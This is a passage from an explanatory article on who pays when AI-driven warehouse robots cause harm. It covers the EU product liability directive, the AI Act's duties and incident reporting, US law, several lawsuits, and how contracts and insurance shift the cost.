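| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
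| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

According to the recitals, the breaches that lead to a presumption of defect include leaving out logging equipment required by law. An arm that jerks while the robot is idle would probably be an obvious malfunction. A smooth swing towards the correct shelf while a worker is reaching for that shelf is less obvious, so the worker might have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases. The worker would not have to explain how the VLA works or why that makes the cause hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

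The directive leaves two gaps in the worker's access to evidence. It regulates disclosure between the parties to a lawsuit but leaves requests to outsiders to national law. National law would therefore apply if the worker sued only the robot maker but the action chunks were on the operator's server and the planner's settings were with another company. A company also can't disclose a log it has already deleted, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat the deletion as a failure to disclose.

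National courts may apply the rules slightly differently. Belgium's government acknowledges that the new disclosure duty goes beyond its existing law, according to Reed Smith. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### Duties along the AI Act's value chain

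The AI Act requires companies to take precautions but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and monitor it after the sale. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and stop using it if it presents a serious risk. An employer must also tell affected workers before it introduces a high-risk system. A breach of these duties can still support a negligence claim, and a provider's breach of a safety requirement can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

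Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a component or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what help it will give. Free, open-source tools and components are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose models.

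Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have also had to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' abilities and limits. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. The warehouse's planner is probably a general-purpose model. The VLA may not be one if it outputs only movements, because the indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines includes the ability to generate language, images or video.

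EUROGIP explains that the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules to spare manufacturers a second assessment of the same machine. But the duties that the Commission must carry over into machinery law do not include Article 25. The integrator of an ordinary warehouse robot therefore can't count on the Act to make a model provider help after an accident, and should secure that help by contract.

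For toys and medical devices that remain directly under the Act, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply where product law gives equal or better protection, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. These articles include the duty to help in Article 25, but not the deployer's duties or incident reporting.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.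 The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The maker of a cloud-connected robot should therefore preserve a copy of the old model before sending out a corrective update that overwrites it. If other robots are in danger, the maker can stop them while it prepares the report.

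Article 73 will not apply directly to most warehouse robots because of the change to machinery law. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists serious-incident reporting among the duties that new machinery rules must reflect. Until those rules apply, product safety and workplace accident rules require some reports, but these may not identify the model version or the action chunk.

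American employers must report a work-related death to the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. The rule applies whether or not a robot was involved, and it does not require the model provider to report anything.

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is a more useful example for robots. Since 2021, the American road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact. A 2025 revision set a five-day deadline for the most serious crashes. The agency publishes data from the reports, so outsiders can look for patterns across companies.

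A reporting system for robots should improve on this example. The crash data omit the distance each fleet has driven, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. Companies can also keep some details confidential. A robot report should include hours of operation, the number of robots in use, model versions, and whether a remote helper was in control. Reports of near misses would also be useful, but companies would need a narrow definition to avoid filing thousands of reports about harmless stops.

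Authorities also have to check what companies tell them. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's initial reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration omitted the dragging, although video had recorded it. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

### The AI liability rules that the EU withdrew

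The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have given people who had to prove fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. This could have helped the visiting driver sue a careless operator, whereas the new product liability rules mainly apply to manufacturers and suppliers.

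Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about reviving AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that manufacturers already pay when a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

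Neither argument addresses the gap very well. The law already treats a defective robot that injures someone much like the charger, and the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone. The gap concerns careless users of AI, purely financial losses, and accidents during testing, before a company has sold a robot or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes harm during testing as part of the renewed debate, and van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover it.

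### How American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. An influential summary of that law defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, and courts disagree about software supplied on its own. Software built into a robot is easier to treat as part of a defective machine. A planner that the operator rents over a network might count as a service, and then the injured worker would usually have to prove negligence.

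In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of its app, not the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the issue. A lawyer could argue that the movements a VLA generates are even less like ideas than a chatbot's words, but the decision doesn't bind other courts.

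The supplier of a general component may have another defence. Under a widely used American rule, it is liable if the component itself is defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component and that integration made the finished product defective. A provider that only offered a general VLA for download would be in a stronger position than one that helped the integrator adapt it to the aisles.

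An injured worker who receives accident insurance can usually still sue the robot's maker. The insurer can often recover its payments from what the maker pays the worker. But in most states, the maker can't demand a contribution from the employer unless the employer agreed to one by contract. The operator's decision to move the shelf might therefore cost it little beyond higher insurance premiums.

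### Two lawsuits in which records mattered

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a California federal court in November 2025. He alleged that Figure fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it fired him for poor performance.

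This is an employment case, and the complaint does not show that Figure's robots are defective. The important records are impact measurements, successive versions of the company's safety plan, and Gruendel's written warnings. If a similar robot later injured someone, such documents could help show what its maker had known, which a log of joint movements from the day of the accident would not.

The other case concerned a partly automated car. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The car had sent crash data to Tesla's servers soon after the impact, but the company said for years that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered evidence of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. Telemetry can therefore help an injured person even when the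 maker doesn't produce it, if the machine keeps a trace of what it sent.

The jury assessed compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million, and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, so the division of responsibility affected how much the victims could recover from Tesla. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a driver's mistake could not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owed other people.

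### How contracts and insurance move the cost

When several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the worker is owed €300,000 and the robot maker pays it all. If national law assigns 50% of the responsibility to the robot maker, 30% to the model provider and 20% to the integrator, the maker can seek €90,000 from the provider and €60,000 from the integrator, which would leave it paying €150,000.

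Now suppose the model provider's terms limit its liability to the previous year's fees, and the robot maker paid €24,000 in fees that year. If the clause is valid and covers this claim, the maker recovers €24,000 instead of €90,000, and its final cost rises to €216,000. The worker still receives €300,000. The directive prevents contracts from limiting what a liable company owes an injured person. This protection also covers an injured owner who clicked "accept" on the robot's terms of use.

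The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a very small or small software company. This may help a start-up sell its model, but it gives the robot maker more reason to inspect that model before using it. For larger companies, national law determines whether a limit on repayment is valid.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for certain losses. The integrator might promise to cover claims caused by its fine-tuning, while the robot maker covers claims caused by the motor controller. If the contract doesn't say who has to prove the cause, the companies may end up arguing again about what caused the accident. They should also agree on which logs to exchange and who pays for an independent investigation.

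Contracts matter even more for financial losses without injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive does not cover such losses. A warehouse that misses a day's deliveries because its hosted planner is unavailable suffers a similar loss.

An indemnity is worthless if the company that gave it has no money. Insurance can reduce this risk, but the directive does not require robot makers to buy it. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies for gaps. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Whether such an exclusion applies to a VLA may be unclear, because a VLA generates movements instead of text or pictures. A robot maker should therefore settle the question with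 its insurer before an accident.

An insurer that has paid the worker can take over the worker's claim where national law or a contract allows it. It may then use the directive's disclosure rules against the robot maker. If all the liable companies are insolvent and uninsured, countries may compensate victims from a special fund, but they do not have to create one.

### Does anyone still need to trace the cause?

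Joint liability is a strong argument against expensive tracing. If the robot was defective and its maker can pay, the injured worker can recover full compensation through one successful claim against the maker. The worker does not need to know whether the model provider deserves 30% or 40% of the blame, and shouldn't have to wait years while six companies compare logs.

This argument applies only after the worker has shown that a product was defective, perhaps with the help of a presumption. The directive does not make an operator jointly liable merely for using a safe robot carelessly. In Florida and other states that divide compensation by fault, each party's share of the fault can also determine how much the victim receives.

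The companies need to trace the cause of the harm to recover money from one another, but they could avoid much of this work by agreeing in advance to pay fixed shares of any compensation. Fixed shares are sensible for small claims, since an expert investigation could easily cost more than a €2,000 payout, but they can weaken the companies' incentive to prevent serious accidents.

Suppose a €40,000 improvement to a model would prevent €100,000 in expected losses. A provider that bears a fixed 30% share of the losses would save only €30,000, so it would have no financial reason to make the improvement. If investigators could reliably assign the full loss to the provider, it would save €100,000 and the improvement would be worthwhile. But if they could prove its responsibility in only three cases out of ten, because they could not reproduce its hosted model, its expected saving would fall to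 €30,000 again.

Even with perfect incentives, engineers would need to know what to repair. The robot maker can compensate the worker without anyone learning whether the other robots need a different model, a cleaner camera or a new rule about moving shelves.
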